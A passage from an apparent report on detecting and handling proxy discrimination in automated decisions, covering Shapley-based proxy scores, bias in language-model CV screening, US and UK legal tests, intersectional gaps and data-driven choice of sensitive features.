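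$$v^{\text{Acc}}(X_S) = I(Y;\,X_S \mid A,\,X_{S^c}),$$

where $X_{S^c}$ stands for all the other columns. This is the information about the label that would be lost without the set. The discrimination coefficient multiplies three quantities:

$$v^{D}(X_S) = SI(Y;\,A,X_S)\cdot I(A;X_S)\cdot I(A;X_S\mid Y).$$

$SI$, the shared information, is the information about the label that the columns and the sensitive feature both provide. Khodadadian and colleagues calculate it by subtracting the part that only $A$ provides from $I(Y;A)$. They define that part as the smallest value of $I(Y;A\mid X_S)$ among all joint distributions that keep the observed relationships between $Y$ and $A$ and between $Y$ and $X_S$. The second factor measures how much the columns reveal about the sensitive feature, and the third measures how much they reveal about it among people with the same label. The coefficient is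 zero if any factor is zero, so a column that reveals sex but is unrelated to the label scores zero.

To get a score for column $i$ alone, they use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq [n]\setminus i} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of columns. The formula gives each column the average amount by which it raises $v$ when the columns are added in a random order.

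This method can detect the coin-flip proxy. Suppose the label matches $A$ for 90% of people in each group. Measured in bits, the three factors for the two columns together are 0.53, 1 and 0.47, and their product is 0.25. Each column alone has a coefficient of 0, so the Shapley value splits the 0.25 equally between them.

But the third factor lowers the pair's coefficient when the label closely matches $A$. The coefficient falls to 0.07 if they match for 99% of people, and to 0 if they match for everyone. If a company's managers gave good evaluations to every man and no woman, every column would get a discrimination score of zero. The method depends on the label being correct, so a team should check the label for bias before relying on the scores.

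Khodadadian and colleagues tested the scores on simulated data with five columns. They trained a neural network with all five, then removed one column at a time and averaged the results over 100 runs. Removing the column with the highest discrimination score reduced the difference between the groups' predictions the most. Removing the two columns with the highest accuracy scores raised the error the most.

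They then scored five columns from COMPAS, using the records of 3,247 African American and 2,087 white defendants.

| Column | Accuracy score (× 100) | Discrimination score (× 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.79 | 6.09 |
| Number of prior offences | 3.61 | 5.05 |
| Length of stay | 1.83 | 2.31 |
| Sex | 0.42 | 1.68 |
| Charge degree | 0.17 | 1.39 |

Removing age or prior offences again reduced the difference between the groups' predictions the most. Prior offences is also the most useful column for accuracy, so the scores alone don't determine whether to keep it. Khodadadian and colleagues combine the two scores as $\phi^{\text{Acc}}_i - \alpha\,\phi^D_i$, but the user must choose $\alpha$, and the method provides no way to determine the right value. Charge degree ranks last of the five when $\alpha$ is 1,000, but age ranks last when $\alpha$ is 3,500.

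These experiments used only five columns. An exact calculation for 50 columns would involve more than $10^{15}$ subsets, and no team has enough records to estimate how so many columns vary together. A team could instead sample subsets at random or score only a shortlist of columns, but it might miss some combinations.

### Proxies in free text

Many hiring systems now use language models to read whole CVs. Even with the name deleted, dialect, membership of a women's society, a career gap that suggests maternity leave, and many other clues can reveal sensitive features.

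Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 language models on anonymised CVs for 100 real job advertisements in Singapore. They wrote one neutral CV for each job, then made 40 versions that differed only in the applicant's languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. In each version, these details suggested one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders.

The models Tan and colleagues tested identified ethnicity with F1 scores of at least 0.92 and gender with at least 0.91, where 1 is perfect. To find out which details mattered, the researchers gave one model, Gemini 3 Flash, different amounts of information.

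| Details in the CV | F1 for gender |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.98 |

The languages listed on a CV were enough to identify ethnicity almost perfectly, but identifying gender required combining several clues. Checking hobbies alone would therefore understate how much a CV reveals about gender.

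Tan and colleagues also measured whether these details changed the models' decisions. When a model compared each version with the neutral CV, versions suggesting a Chinese man generally did best and those suggesting Indian applicants did worst. The gap in win rates between the best and worst groups averaged about 6.5 percentage points. Asking models to explain their decisions did not reliably reduce the gaps. Some activities might reasonably count as evidence of skill, but a smaller test varied only the stated language, and no job required a particular one. The version associated with Chinese applicants still won most often in all four models tested.

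These effects may differ in size in real applications because Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical details. Real CVs may contain weaker clues, or clues that nobody thought to include in the experiment.

Simple word counts are a poor substitute for such tests. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German CVs written by language models and found no systematic difference in length by gender or ethnicity. Men's and women's CVs also used similar numbers of words associated with ambition or with warmth. A team that checked only these counts would find no proxy, even if the hobbies in the same CVs revealed each applicant's gender.

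For a better check, the team first trains a classifier to predict the sensitive feature from the redacted text, then gives the hiring model pairs of CVs that differ only in the suspected clue. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses 24,024 Black–white pairs of CVs for each model.

### No column, no proxy

All the association tests above compare the data with a sensitive feature $A$. Nobody runs them if $A$ is not on the sensitive list, and they can't be run if $A$ hasn't been measured. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) proves a version of this limit for a method based on logical rules, which finds no proxies for a protected variable if the background knowledge doesn't mention it.

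A finding of no proxies applies only to the sensitive features the team tested. One engineer told Black and colleagues that lenders mostly test credit models for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law covers other characteristics. A variable on such a lender's green list could still be a strong proxy for religion. The list should state which sensitive features the lender tested each variable against.

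If a hiring team has no data on disability, it can't test whether the length of an applicant's career gaps is associated with disability. An expert reading the column names might still point out that long gaps often follow illness. The team could then collect disability data from a sample of volunteers and measure how strong the proxy is.

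## What should a team do with a proxy it has found?

A hiring team might find that years of continuous employment is a proxy for sex, because more women than men have taken career breaks to look after children. The team can drop the column, keep it and record why, transform it, replace it with a more direct measure of what the job needs, or constrain the model's results.

### Five options for one variable

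In an invented example, 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and the company has 400 interview places. It gives them to the 250 men and 150 women who have worked for at least five years without a break. Including people who took breaks, 300 men and 250 women have at least five years' experience. Of these, 80% would do the job well, whether or not they took a break, compared with 40% of the other applicants. When more people qualify than there are places, the company picks among them at random.

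| Option | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Would do the job well (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep continuous employment | 50% | 30% | 0.60 | 320 |
| Drop it and use nothing else | 40% | 40% | 1.00 | 248 |
| Replace it with total experience | 44% | 36% | 0.83 | 320 |
| Transform it so that leave doesn't count as a break | 44% | 36% | 0.81 | 320 |
| Keep it, but limit the gap to 5 percentage points | 42.5% | 37.5% | 0.88 | 266 |

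Keeping the column is hard to justify here, because total experience predicts performance equally well and excludes fewer women. A company might have a better case if the job required skills that fade without practice, but then it could measure how recently each applicant had used those skills, which is more directly relevant.

Dropping the column removes the gap, but the company loses its only information about experience and interviews 72 fewer people who would do well.

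Total experience does best in this example, but it favours older applicants. British age discrimination law also protects the young, so a British employer would have to test the new measure by age.

The transformation counts parental and medical leave as employment, and we assume that 60 of the women and 10 of the men with broken records took such leave. To apply it, the company has to know why people took breaks. California's employment rules generally prohibit questions that directly or indirectly identify an applicant's protected characteristics, so asking for the reason could be unlawful there. Another common transformation subtracts each sex's average from the column, but the company then needs to know every applicant's sex when it decides.

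To meet the constraint with only this column, the model has to select 55% of people with a long unbroken record and 30% of everyone else. Many of the people it adds have little experience. Under the same constraint, a model that uses total experience would reach the same ratio of 0.88 but select about 298 good performers instead of 266, so improving the measure before adding a constraint is worthwhile.

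Each option in the table fills the same 400 places, but published comparisons often don't hold the number of selections constant. Goethals and colleagues found that on the Adult data, one method of reducing bias gave a favourable prediction to 0.5% of people and another to 39.3%, although 23.9% actually have the favourable label. Comparing the accuracy of two such models gives an employer with a fixed number of interviews little help in choosing between them. A method can even improve a fairness measure while selecting fewer people from the disadvantaged group.

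They also examine when a repair should change the order of people within a group. Suppose a model gives every woman 90% of the score it would give an equally qualified man. If the cut-off is 0.5, a woman needs qualifications that would earn a man about 0.56. The model still ranks women correctly relative to each other, so lowering their cut-off to 0.45 solves the problem without reordering anyone. However, US law has prohibited different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests since 1991.

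Continuous employment causes a different problem because it underrates only the women who took breaks. An experienced woman who took leave and a woman with little experience both have short unbroken records, so a lower cut-off for all women would not rank the first above the second. Here the company needs to reorder people within the group, which it can do by using total experience.

### The case for always dropping proxies

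A rule that bans every proxy is simple to state and easy to audit. It also prevents a manager from justifying a proxy with a business reason invented after seeing whom it excludes. If a proxy adds almost nothing to a model's accuracy, dropping it is usually sensible.

Almost every useful column correlates at least slightly with some sensitive feature. In a large dataset, banning every column with a statistically significant association would leave almost nothing to build a model from. Goethals and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that even a strong correlation may not make a variable illegitimate, and give education in hiring as an example.

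Other columns can also take over the work of the one that the team removes. Suppose a least-squares model scores applicants on years of continuous employment, $X_1$, and years in their latest job, $X_2$, with weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. If the team drops $X_1$ and fits the model again, the weight on $X_2$ becomes $\beta_2 + \beta_1\delta$, where $\delta$ is the slope from a regression of $X_1$ on $X_2$. The gap between men's and women's average scores changes as follows:

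$$\beta_1 d_1 + \beta_2 d_2 \;\longrightarrow\; (\beta_2 + \beta_1\delta)\,d_2,$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are men's average leads in the two columns. Let $\beta_1$ be 3 points, $\beta_2$ be 0, $d_1$ be 2 years and $\delta$ be 0.8. The original gap is 6 points. If men also lead by 2 years in their latest job, dropping continuous employment reduces the gap only to 4.8 points. If they lead by 3 years, the gap grows to 7.2.

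Removing a proxy can hurt the people it was meant to protect. Suppose 100 applicants have career gaps, and 60 of them mention parental leave on their CVs. Of those 60, 48 would do the job well, compared with 16 of the other 40. A model that uses the mention of leave scores the 60 at 0.80 and the other 40 at 0.40. If the team deletes the mention because it reveals sex, all 100 applicants score 0.64. With a cut-off of 0.7, the model now rejects all 60 people who took parental leave, most of them women.

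Deciding whether to remove a proxy can be hard. In Khodadadian and colleagues' removal experiments on COMPAS, described earlier, the prior-offences column contributed heavily to the racial gap but was also the most useful column for accuracy. The experiments used only five columns, so few others could make up for the lost information. Removing one column from a set of 50 will probably have less effect.

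Ceccon and colleagues' 2025 experiment with biased labels is the better argument for removing a proxy, because dropping the columns most correlated with sex reduced the harm. But they had correct labels to test against, which a company whose managers have been unfair for years does not have.

### The case for keeping whatever predicts

The opposite view is that a company should use any variable that improves its predictions, since a more accurate model turns away fewer suitable people. This argument depends on the label measuring the right thing.

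Suppose the company in the first example judges performance by managers' evaluations, and managers give poor marks to a quarter of the good workers who have taken breaks. Experienced people with and without breaks still do equally well, but the records now list only 60% of those with breaks as good performers, compared with 80% of those without, so continuous employment looks like a useful predictor. If the company tests total experience, the fairer measure, against these records, the number of good performers appears to fall from 320 to 298. The true number is still 320, and the apparent drop comes entirely from the managers' bias.

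Even an accurate prediction from a fair label may not be a legitimate reason for a decision. Sex helps predict the cost of car insurance claims, but in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums.

Researchers have tried to build legitimate reasons into fairness measures. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) describes conditional statistical parity, which compares groups only among people who are alike on factors considered legitimate. In the hiring example, the original rule selects 83% of experienced men and 60% of experienced women. A rule based on total experience selects 73% of both, so it satisfies conditional parity if experience is the legitimate factor. But if the company declares continuous employment the legitimate factor, its original rule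 also passes, because it selects every man and every woman with a long unbroken record.

Another definition they describe, from research on cause and effect, finds no proxy discrimination if changing the proxy would leave the average prediction unchanged:

$$E[\hat{Y} \mid \mathrm{do}(P=p)] = E[\hat{Y} \mid \mathrm{do}(P=p')] \quad \text{for all } p, p'.$$

Here $\mathrm{do}(P=p)$ means setting the proxy to $p$ rather than observing that value. Continuous employment fails this test, and total experience would too if someone called it a proxy. For both formulas, a person has to decide which variables are acceptable before calculating anything.

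### What makes a proxy unlawful

The law gives some guidance on what to do with a proxy, but rules differ on whether intent, correlation or effect makes a proxy forbidden. Under Regulation B, the US credit rule, the test is now intent.

The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) defines a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act". An earlier draft required only that it be "correlated", according to *California's Proposed Regulation on Automated Decision-Making* by SHRM, an association for human resources professionals. The final definition is narrower but includes no numerical threshold for the correlation. The rules took effect on 1 October 2025, according to *California Leads the Way with New Regulations Addressing Use of AI* by the law firm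 Foley & Lardner.

In California, an employer breaks the rules by using a proxy that discriminates on a protected basis, unless the employer has a defence. A close correlation with a protected characteristic isn't enough to make a variable unlawful. An employer may use a neutral selection method that has an adverse impact only if the method is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Council's definition of adverse impact refers to the 1978 version of the Uniform Guidelines, so it may well survive in California even if the EEOC repeals the federal guidelines.

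The legal definition of a protected characteristic can include some apparent proxies. Under the California Fair Employment & Housing Council's *Regulations Regarding National Origin Discrimination* (2025), national origin includes having a name associated with a national origin group and attending schools or religious institutions that such a group generally uses. A team that treats surname or school as merely correlated with national origin could therefore underestimate its legal risk.

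An Illinois law in force since 1 January 2026 names one proxy variable, zip codes. It prohibits employers from using AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" and from using "zip codes as a proxy for protected classes". The legal blog Byte Back quotes both passages in *Illinois Passes Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Employment Settings* (2024). The bill originally dealt with zip codes only as a proxy for race, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3773*.

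The first prohibition depends on effect. The second is less clear, because an employer might use zip codes to estimate commuting time without meaning them to stand for race. Using travel time instead would avoid zip codes, but a racial gap could remain and the first prohibition would still apply. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Illinois Passes New Law to Address AI in the Workplace* (2024), reads the law as implying that employers should avoid other proxies too. That is sensible advice, although the zip code clause mentions no others. The state proposed rules in May 2026, mainly about telling people when employers use AI, but postponed them on 2 June. The law still applies, as Seyfarth notes in *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026).

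Insurance needs a different test because insurers are supposed to charge more for higher risks. Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, enacted in 2021, covers insurers' use of outside consumer data, including location. Its test is met when the data correlates with a protected characteristic such as race and its use has a disproportionately negative outcome for a group with that characteristic. That outcome must also exceed the data's reasonable correlation with the insurance practice, including losses and costs. Suppose people in mostly Black postcodes pay 20% more for car insurance, and their claims cost 12% more. The higher claims would explain part of the price difference, and the insurer would have to account for the rest.

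UK equality law is also concerned mainly with effect. A neutral practice that puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. *If you're discriminated against*, by Acas, Britain's workplace advice service, gives the example of a business that advertises a senior job only to its own staff. If everyone who could apply is a man, this could be indirect sex discrimination even though the business didn't intend it.

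The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, has looked at the effects of proxies in LinkedIn's tools for targeting job advertisements. The ODI's *Data Ethics Professionals #16*, a notice for a talk by the regulator's AI compliance lead, lists current employer, education and group membership as possible hidden proxies. Advertising systems that use them can steer women towards care and administrative jobs and men towards better-paid technical ones. The notice describes risks of indirect discrimination but doesn't report that LinkedIn broke the law. Choosing the audience by sex is more serious. *Targeted online advertising*, by the UK recruitment trade body REC, says this is likely to be direct discrimination unless it qualifies as positive action, meaning steps to reduce a group's disadvantage.

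| Rule | Intent | Correlation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B, US credit | Required | Not enough | Not enough |
| California, employment | Not required | Defines a proxy | Unlawful if adverse and not justified |
| Illinois, employment | Unclear for zip codes | No threshold | Covered when AI discriminates in effect |
| Colorado, insurance | Not part of the definition | Required | Required, beyond what insurance costs explain |
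| UK Equality Act, indirect discrimination | Not required | Useful as evidence | Required, unless justified |

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A company that can justify a proxy may still have to give it up if something else would work as well and do less harm. Lawyers call such a substitute a less discriminatory alternative. In the hiring example, total experience is one, because it selects as many good performers as continuous employment and raises the impact ratio from 0.60 to 0.83.

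The rules aren't always clear about who has to find the alternative. Under California's national-origin regulations, an applicant challenging a job-related height requirement must prove that less discriminatory means would be as effective, but an employer that restricts which languages people speak at work must prove that no such alternative exists. DCI Consulting's *CA FEHA Amendments Cheat Sheet* (2026) lists the absence of an alternative among the defences under the state's rules on automated decisions. A company is safer if it looks for less discriminatory alternatives before anybody challenges its model.

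The team starts by writing down what the variable is for, because "predict performance" allows more alternatives than "measure continuous employment". It then builds candidate models using the five options and combinations of them. If $D(m)$ is the gap that model $m$ produces, $U(m)$ is its usefulness and $m_0$ is the current model, the team looks for

$$\min_m D(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(m) \ge U(m_0) - \delta,$$

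where $\delta$ is the loss of usefulness it will accept. With $\delta = 0$, total experience wins in the example. If the company will accept 23 fewer good performers out of 320, it can add the constraint and reach a ratio of 0.88. "As effective" suggests a small $\delta$ without giving a number, so the team should choose one with its reviewers before it sees the results.

A team that searches over many models will also find some that look fair by luck. With 500 people in each group and selection rates near 40%, the measured gap has a standard error of about three percentage points. If the team tried 20 models with the same true gap and independent errors, the best one would appear almost six points better than it was. The team should measure the chosen model's gaps again on new data, for every feature on the sensitive list.

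Companies that buy a model usually can't retrain it, but they remain responsible for how they use it. In *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests running trials and asking developers which groups they trained the model on, what bias they found and what fairness tests they ran. A buyer can then compare the vendor's settings or products as it would compare its own models.

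These questions matter because some vendors operate at a large scale. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes a Stanford University study of more than four million applications to 150 employers, all assessed by one hiring platform. The researchers estimated that about 40,000 more applications from qualified Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the platform had recommended every racial group at the same rate. That estimate shows the size of the gap, but a customer would still need to know which inputs caused it before choosing a repair.

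### What to put on record

For each proxy, the team should record how strongly it was associated with each tested feature and how much it contributed to the gap. The team should also record what the variable is supposed to measure and why they trust the label. "Improves accuracy" is a weak explanation, because a variable can also improve accuracy when the label is biased. A reviewer can check a more specific explanation, such as "The job requires five years' experience, and we count all of it regardless of breaks."

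The team should also record the options it rejected, with their impact ratios and their performance at the same number of selections. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the company looked for an alternative. In the hiring example, the record would show that total experience performed as well as continuous employment, that dropping the column meant selecting 72 fewer good performers, and that the team didn't count leave because it would have had to ask why people took it.

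Employers in California have a particular reason to keep such evidence. In a discrimination case there, anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to both the claim and the defence. The Council's rules mention the quality, efficacy, recency and scope of the testing, its results, and the company's response to them. A two-year-old test that covered only sex would therefore count for less than a recent one covering the whole sensitive list. Employers must also keep selection criteria and data from automated decisions for at least four years.

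Some decisions to keep a variable also come with conditions. Under the same rules, an online application system that ranks people by when they can work may disadvantage applicants because of their religion or a disability. If it does, the employer needs a business justification and must give applicants a way to request an accommodation. The team should record who checks that the request process works, because the justification for ranking by availability depends on it.

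## Which harmed groups can a careful list still miss?

A team can list both sex and age as sensitive features, test each one properly, and still miss people its model harms. For example, a pool of 400 applicants might have 100 people in each combination of sex and age group.

| | Under 40 | 40 or over | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 of 100 selected | 10 of 100 selected | 30% |
| Women | 10 of 100 selected | 50 of 100 selected | 30% |
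| Both sexes | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The model's impact ratio is 1.00 for both sex and age. But it selects 50% of younger men and of older women, and only 10% of older men and of younger women, a ratio of 0.20. Researchers call groups that combine two or more sensitive features, such as younger women, intersectional groups.

In real data, gaps between combined groups rarely cancel out completely when each feature is tested separately. Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue*, rebuilt a published model that predicts strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. The share of actual strokes that the model predicted differed by 1.8 percentage points between Black and white patients and by 3.2 points between men and women. Across the four groups defined by both race and sex, the highest and lowest shares differed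 by 9.4 points.

Some of that increase is guaranteed, because the rate for women is an average of the rates for Black women and white women. The widest gap between combined groups therefore can't be smaller than the gap between the sexes. Combined groups are also smaller, so chance widens the gap further. Souligne and Subbian therefore compared the stroke model's gaps with those expected if group membership were random, and found them no larger. *FairLogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) reports a similar result for a model predicting glaucoma surgery, although that model's combined groups differed by up to 33 points.

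A gap that could be due to chance doesn't prove that a model is fair, because there may be too little data to detect a real gap. Another of their models predicted bleeding in 12,850 people taking antidepressants, of whom 667 had a bleed. Only 183 of the 12,850 were Asian. At the average rate, about 10 of them would have had a bleed, far too few to compare how well the model worked for Asian women and Asian men.

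### Eighty groups in 5,000 records

Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and two disability statuses make 80 groups. A dataset of 5,000 people averages about 62 records per group. If a model selects people at the same underlying rate of 30% in every group, the measured rate for a group of 62 has a standard error of nearly six percentage points. Across 80 such groups, the highest measured rate will typically be around 44% and the lowest around 16%. The impact ratio, which is the lowest rate divided by the highest, would then be about 0.36 even though the underlying rates are equal.

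Real groups are also unequal in size. If 10% of people are disabled, 4% belong to a particular ethnic group and 25% are in a particular age band, we would expect two or three disabled women from that ethnic group and age band among the 5,000.

The FairLogue software can leave out groups below a chosen size. This prevents unreliable estimates but removes those people from the results, so the team should record which groups it dropped. The team can also borrow data. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) supplemented the records of 3,649 Covid patients with those of 8,449 other patients from the same health system, which let the researchers separate racial groups and consider ethnicity as well. Borrowing works best when the outside patients resemble those being studied.

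A team with 5,000 records could start by testing pairs of features. Combining sex and ethnicity gives 10 groups averaging 500 people each. The team can add a third feature where it has a reason to, such as a complaint.

### Repairs can widen the gaps

A standard repair may not close a gap found between combined groups. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) tested 12 repair techniques, alone and in combination, on seven types of model. The repairs usually helped on simulated data with known biases, but mostly didn't help on the real stroke data.

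| Repairs to the stroke models | Runs that narrowed the gap in error rates | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| One technique | 22.3% | 7 points wider |
| Several techniques combined | 26.2% | 16 points wider |

The best combination cut the gap between race–gender groups from 6.3 points to 1.4 with little loss of accuracy. However, Souligne and colleagues chose it from many runs, so part of the improvement may be luck. The choice of model mattered more. Before any repair, two types of model were almost equally good at ranking patients by risk, but one had a gap of 36 points and the other had a gap of 6. A team that tests combined groups before choosing a type of model may not need a repair.

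### What categories hide

Suppose a lender's "Asian" category contains 900 applicants from one ethnic group and 100 from another, and the lender approves 60% of the first group and 20% of the second. The approval rate for the whole category is 56%. If the lender approves 60% of white applicants, the impact ratio is 0.93 for the category but 0.33 for the smaller group.

US health records often code both Indian and Chinese patients as "Asian". In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) examined five risk scores using 418,000 emergency department visits. They found that broad labels hid meaningful differences in how well the scores worked across 26 more detailed groups.

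"Other" is often the least informative category. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) used it for Native Americans, Pacific Islanders, people who declined to state their race and people whose race was unknown, because some of these groups were small. For one hospital database, the category also included Asian and Hispanic patients. The paper provides separate statistics in a supplement. Without them, readers couldn't tell from a good result for "Other" how well a model worked for any of these groups.

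A team can merge groups in training and still keep them apart in testing. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) always measured gaps between the most detailed groups, but training on the most detailed labels did not always produce the smallest gaps, possibly because models overfit small groups.

The same group name may also cover different people in different sources. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) describes how research studies, official statistics and clinics classify race and ethnicity differently. A rate from a published study may therefore not apply to the people a clinic records under the same label.

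Testers also have to decide where to divide age. If a lender approves 60% of people aged 25 to 59 and 20% of everyone younger or older, a split at 40 shows no gap if people from the low-approval ages make up the same share of each group. Regoli and colleagues ask whether testers should treat each year of age as a group, divide people into equal-sized groups or use common age bands, and there is no standard answer. It helps to keep age as a number. In *Fair Forests* (2017), a decision tree trained to be fair on numerical age was fairer at every possible cut-off than a tree trained on a single cut-off was at that cut-off. A tester can plot the approval rate against age before choosing any bands.

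### Hiring tools that pass on average

Pooling different jobs can hide a gap in the same way. The estimate of 40,000 lost applications mentioned earlier comes from a Stanford study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which Dunham reported on in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (June 2026). The study covers 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022.

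All the applicants played online games made by one vendor, pymetrics. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model, and when its researchers pooled all the positions, they found no gap that would prompt scrutiny under the four-fifths rule.

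Bommasani and colleagues also found no such gap in the pooled data. They then tested each position with at least 30 applicants who stated their race. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of positions tested.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended overall (white applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
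| Overall impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations there at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The 26% that Dunham gives as the share of Black applicants affected is the share of their applications. A higher share of Black applicants, 30.7%, applied to at least one of these positions.

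Co-author Sarah Bana explained to Dunham that if a vendor's models favour a group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs, the average can look balanced. The arithmetic is the same as in the table of men and women above, with the job in place of the second attribute. Official guidance on New York City's audit law appears to merge data across positions and even employers, so an audit that follows it could miss these differences between jobs.

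Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures to understate the problem because about 60% of applicants did not state their race and the study excludes small positions. But they had data from only one vendor. They also couldn't tell whether rejected applicants would have done the jobs well, or whether a less discriminatory model was available.

### Groups that no statute names

The same study found a group whose members shared no attribute except rejection. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendations, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. In a simulation, at least 52 of 495 models would have recommended each applicant in a sample of 939, so none was unsuitable for every position. But applicants would have had to apply to 25 positions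 to reduce their chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented CVs to 108 large companies and found that the companies' rejections were close to independent. The contrast probably overstates the effect of sharing a vendor, because the researchers designed the CVs to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so employers might reject the same weak applicants even without a shared vendor. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) also questions how much an applicant gains from passing the first screening without getting the job.

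Other groups that the list doesn't name appear as clusters in the data. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO used a simple set of rules to choose which students to investigate for wrongly claiming a grant for living away from home. Students scored higher if they were younger, in vocational education or living near their parents. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation.

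In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could have found the problem without data on migration. Their software starts with all the students in one cluster. It repeatedly splits the cluster where the risk classification varies most, stopping before the clusters become too small. It then checks the differences on records it has held back. For 214,599 students in 2014, it produced three clusters.

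| Typical members | Share of students | Classed as high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students living far from their parents | 26% | 3% | 10% |
| Students in higher professional education | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational students living near their parents | 16% | 50% | 41% |

This was an easy test, because the software clustered students by the same three characteristics that the rules used. The link with migration came from national statistics. Without those, auditors would have seen only that vocational students who lived near their parents were often classed as high risk. Holstege and colleagues accept that clusters alone can't establish discrimination. But by the same estimate, 59% of the students in the last cluster had a Dutch or European background. The rules scored them in the same way as the other students in the cluster, although equality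 law doesn't protect people for being vocational students.

### Letting the data choose the features

In *A Statistical Approach to Detect Sensitive Features in a Group Fairness Setting*, Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte (2023) propose choosing sensitive features by calculation. They object that teams usually choose them subjectively, before looking at the data. They define sensitive features as those that lead to unequal outcomes, and they look for them without training a model by measuring how strongly each feature depends on the label.

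Their starting point is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion:

$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{\text{tr}(K_x H K_y H)}{(n-1)^2}.$$

For $n$ people, the matrix $K_x$ contains the similarity of each pair on the feature, and $K_y$ contains their similarity on the label. The matrix $H$ subtracts averages, and tr adds up the diagonal. HSIC is high when people who are alike on the feature also tend to have the same label. If similarity is the product of two people's values, HSIC equals the squared covariance. Other definitions of similarity also detect relationships that don't follow a straight line.

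Because HSIC depends on the scale of the data, Pelegrina and colleagues use a normalised version:

$$\text{NOCCO} = \text{tr}(R_x R_y), \qquad R_x = HK_xH\,(HK_xH + n\epsilon I)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\epsilon$ is a small constant and $R_y$ has the same form. For two yes-or-no columns, the result is close to the squared correlation. A candidate feature counts as sensitive if its score is at least the median for all the features in the dataset.

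| Dataset | Median score | Usual sensitive features | Features the method selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.064 | Age, race, sex | Marital status, relationship |
| COMPAS | 0.039 | Race, sex | Race, age |
| US law students | 0.064 | Race, sex | Race |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.279 | Sex, education, marital status | None |

Pelegrina and colleagues then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on each dataset. Features with higher scores generally had larger gaps between groups, so the score helps predict where gaps will appear.

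The median is a poor threshold, though. It is seven times as high for the Taiwanese data as for COMPAS, probably because the Taiwanese data has many columns on payment history, which predicts default well. A lender could take sex off its list by adding more payment columns, without changing anything for women. The method also tests one feature at a time, so in the example of 400 applicants, sex and age would both score zero if past selections were the label. Pelegrina and colleagues leave combinations of features to future work.

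A more basic objection is that we can't tell from a statistical disparity alone whether it is unfair. In the Adult dataset, education and weekly working hours also scored above the median. Pelegrina and colleagues set both aside because they did not consider those differences unfair, which is the kind of subjective judgement they wanted to avoid. They also conclude that there is no need to prohibit features that produce no disparity. But an employer who marks women down is discriminating even if past data shows no gap between the sexes. The method is therefore better for adding a feature the team has overlooked, such as marital status, than for removing one.

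### Neighbourhoods and other social conditions

Tang, London and colleagues have argued since 2025 that fairness work should examine social determinants (*Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, 2026). These are conditions of a place or institution, such as school funding per pupil, that many people share and that social forces largely shape. A zip code is only a label for an area, though it can stand in for several social determinants.

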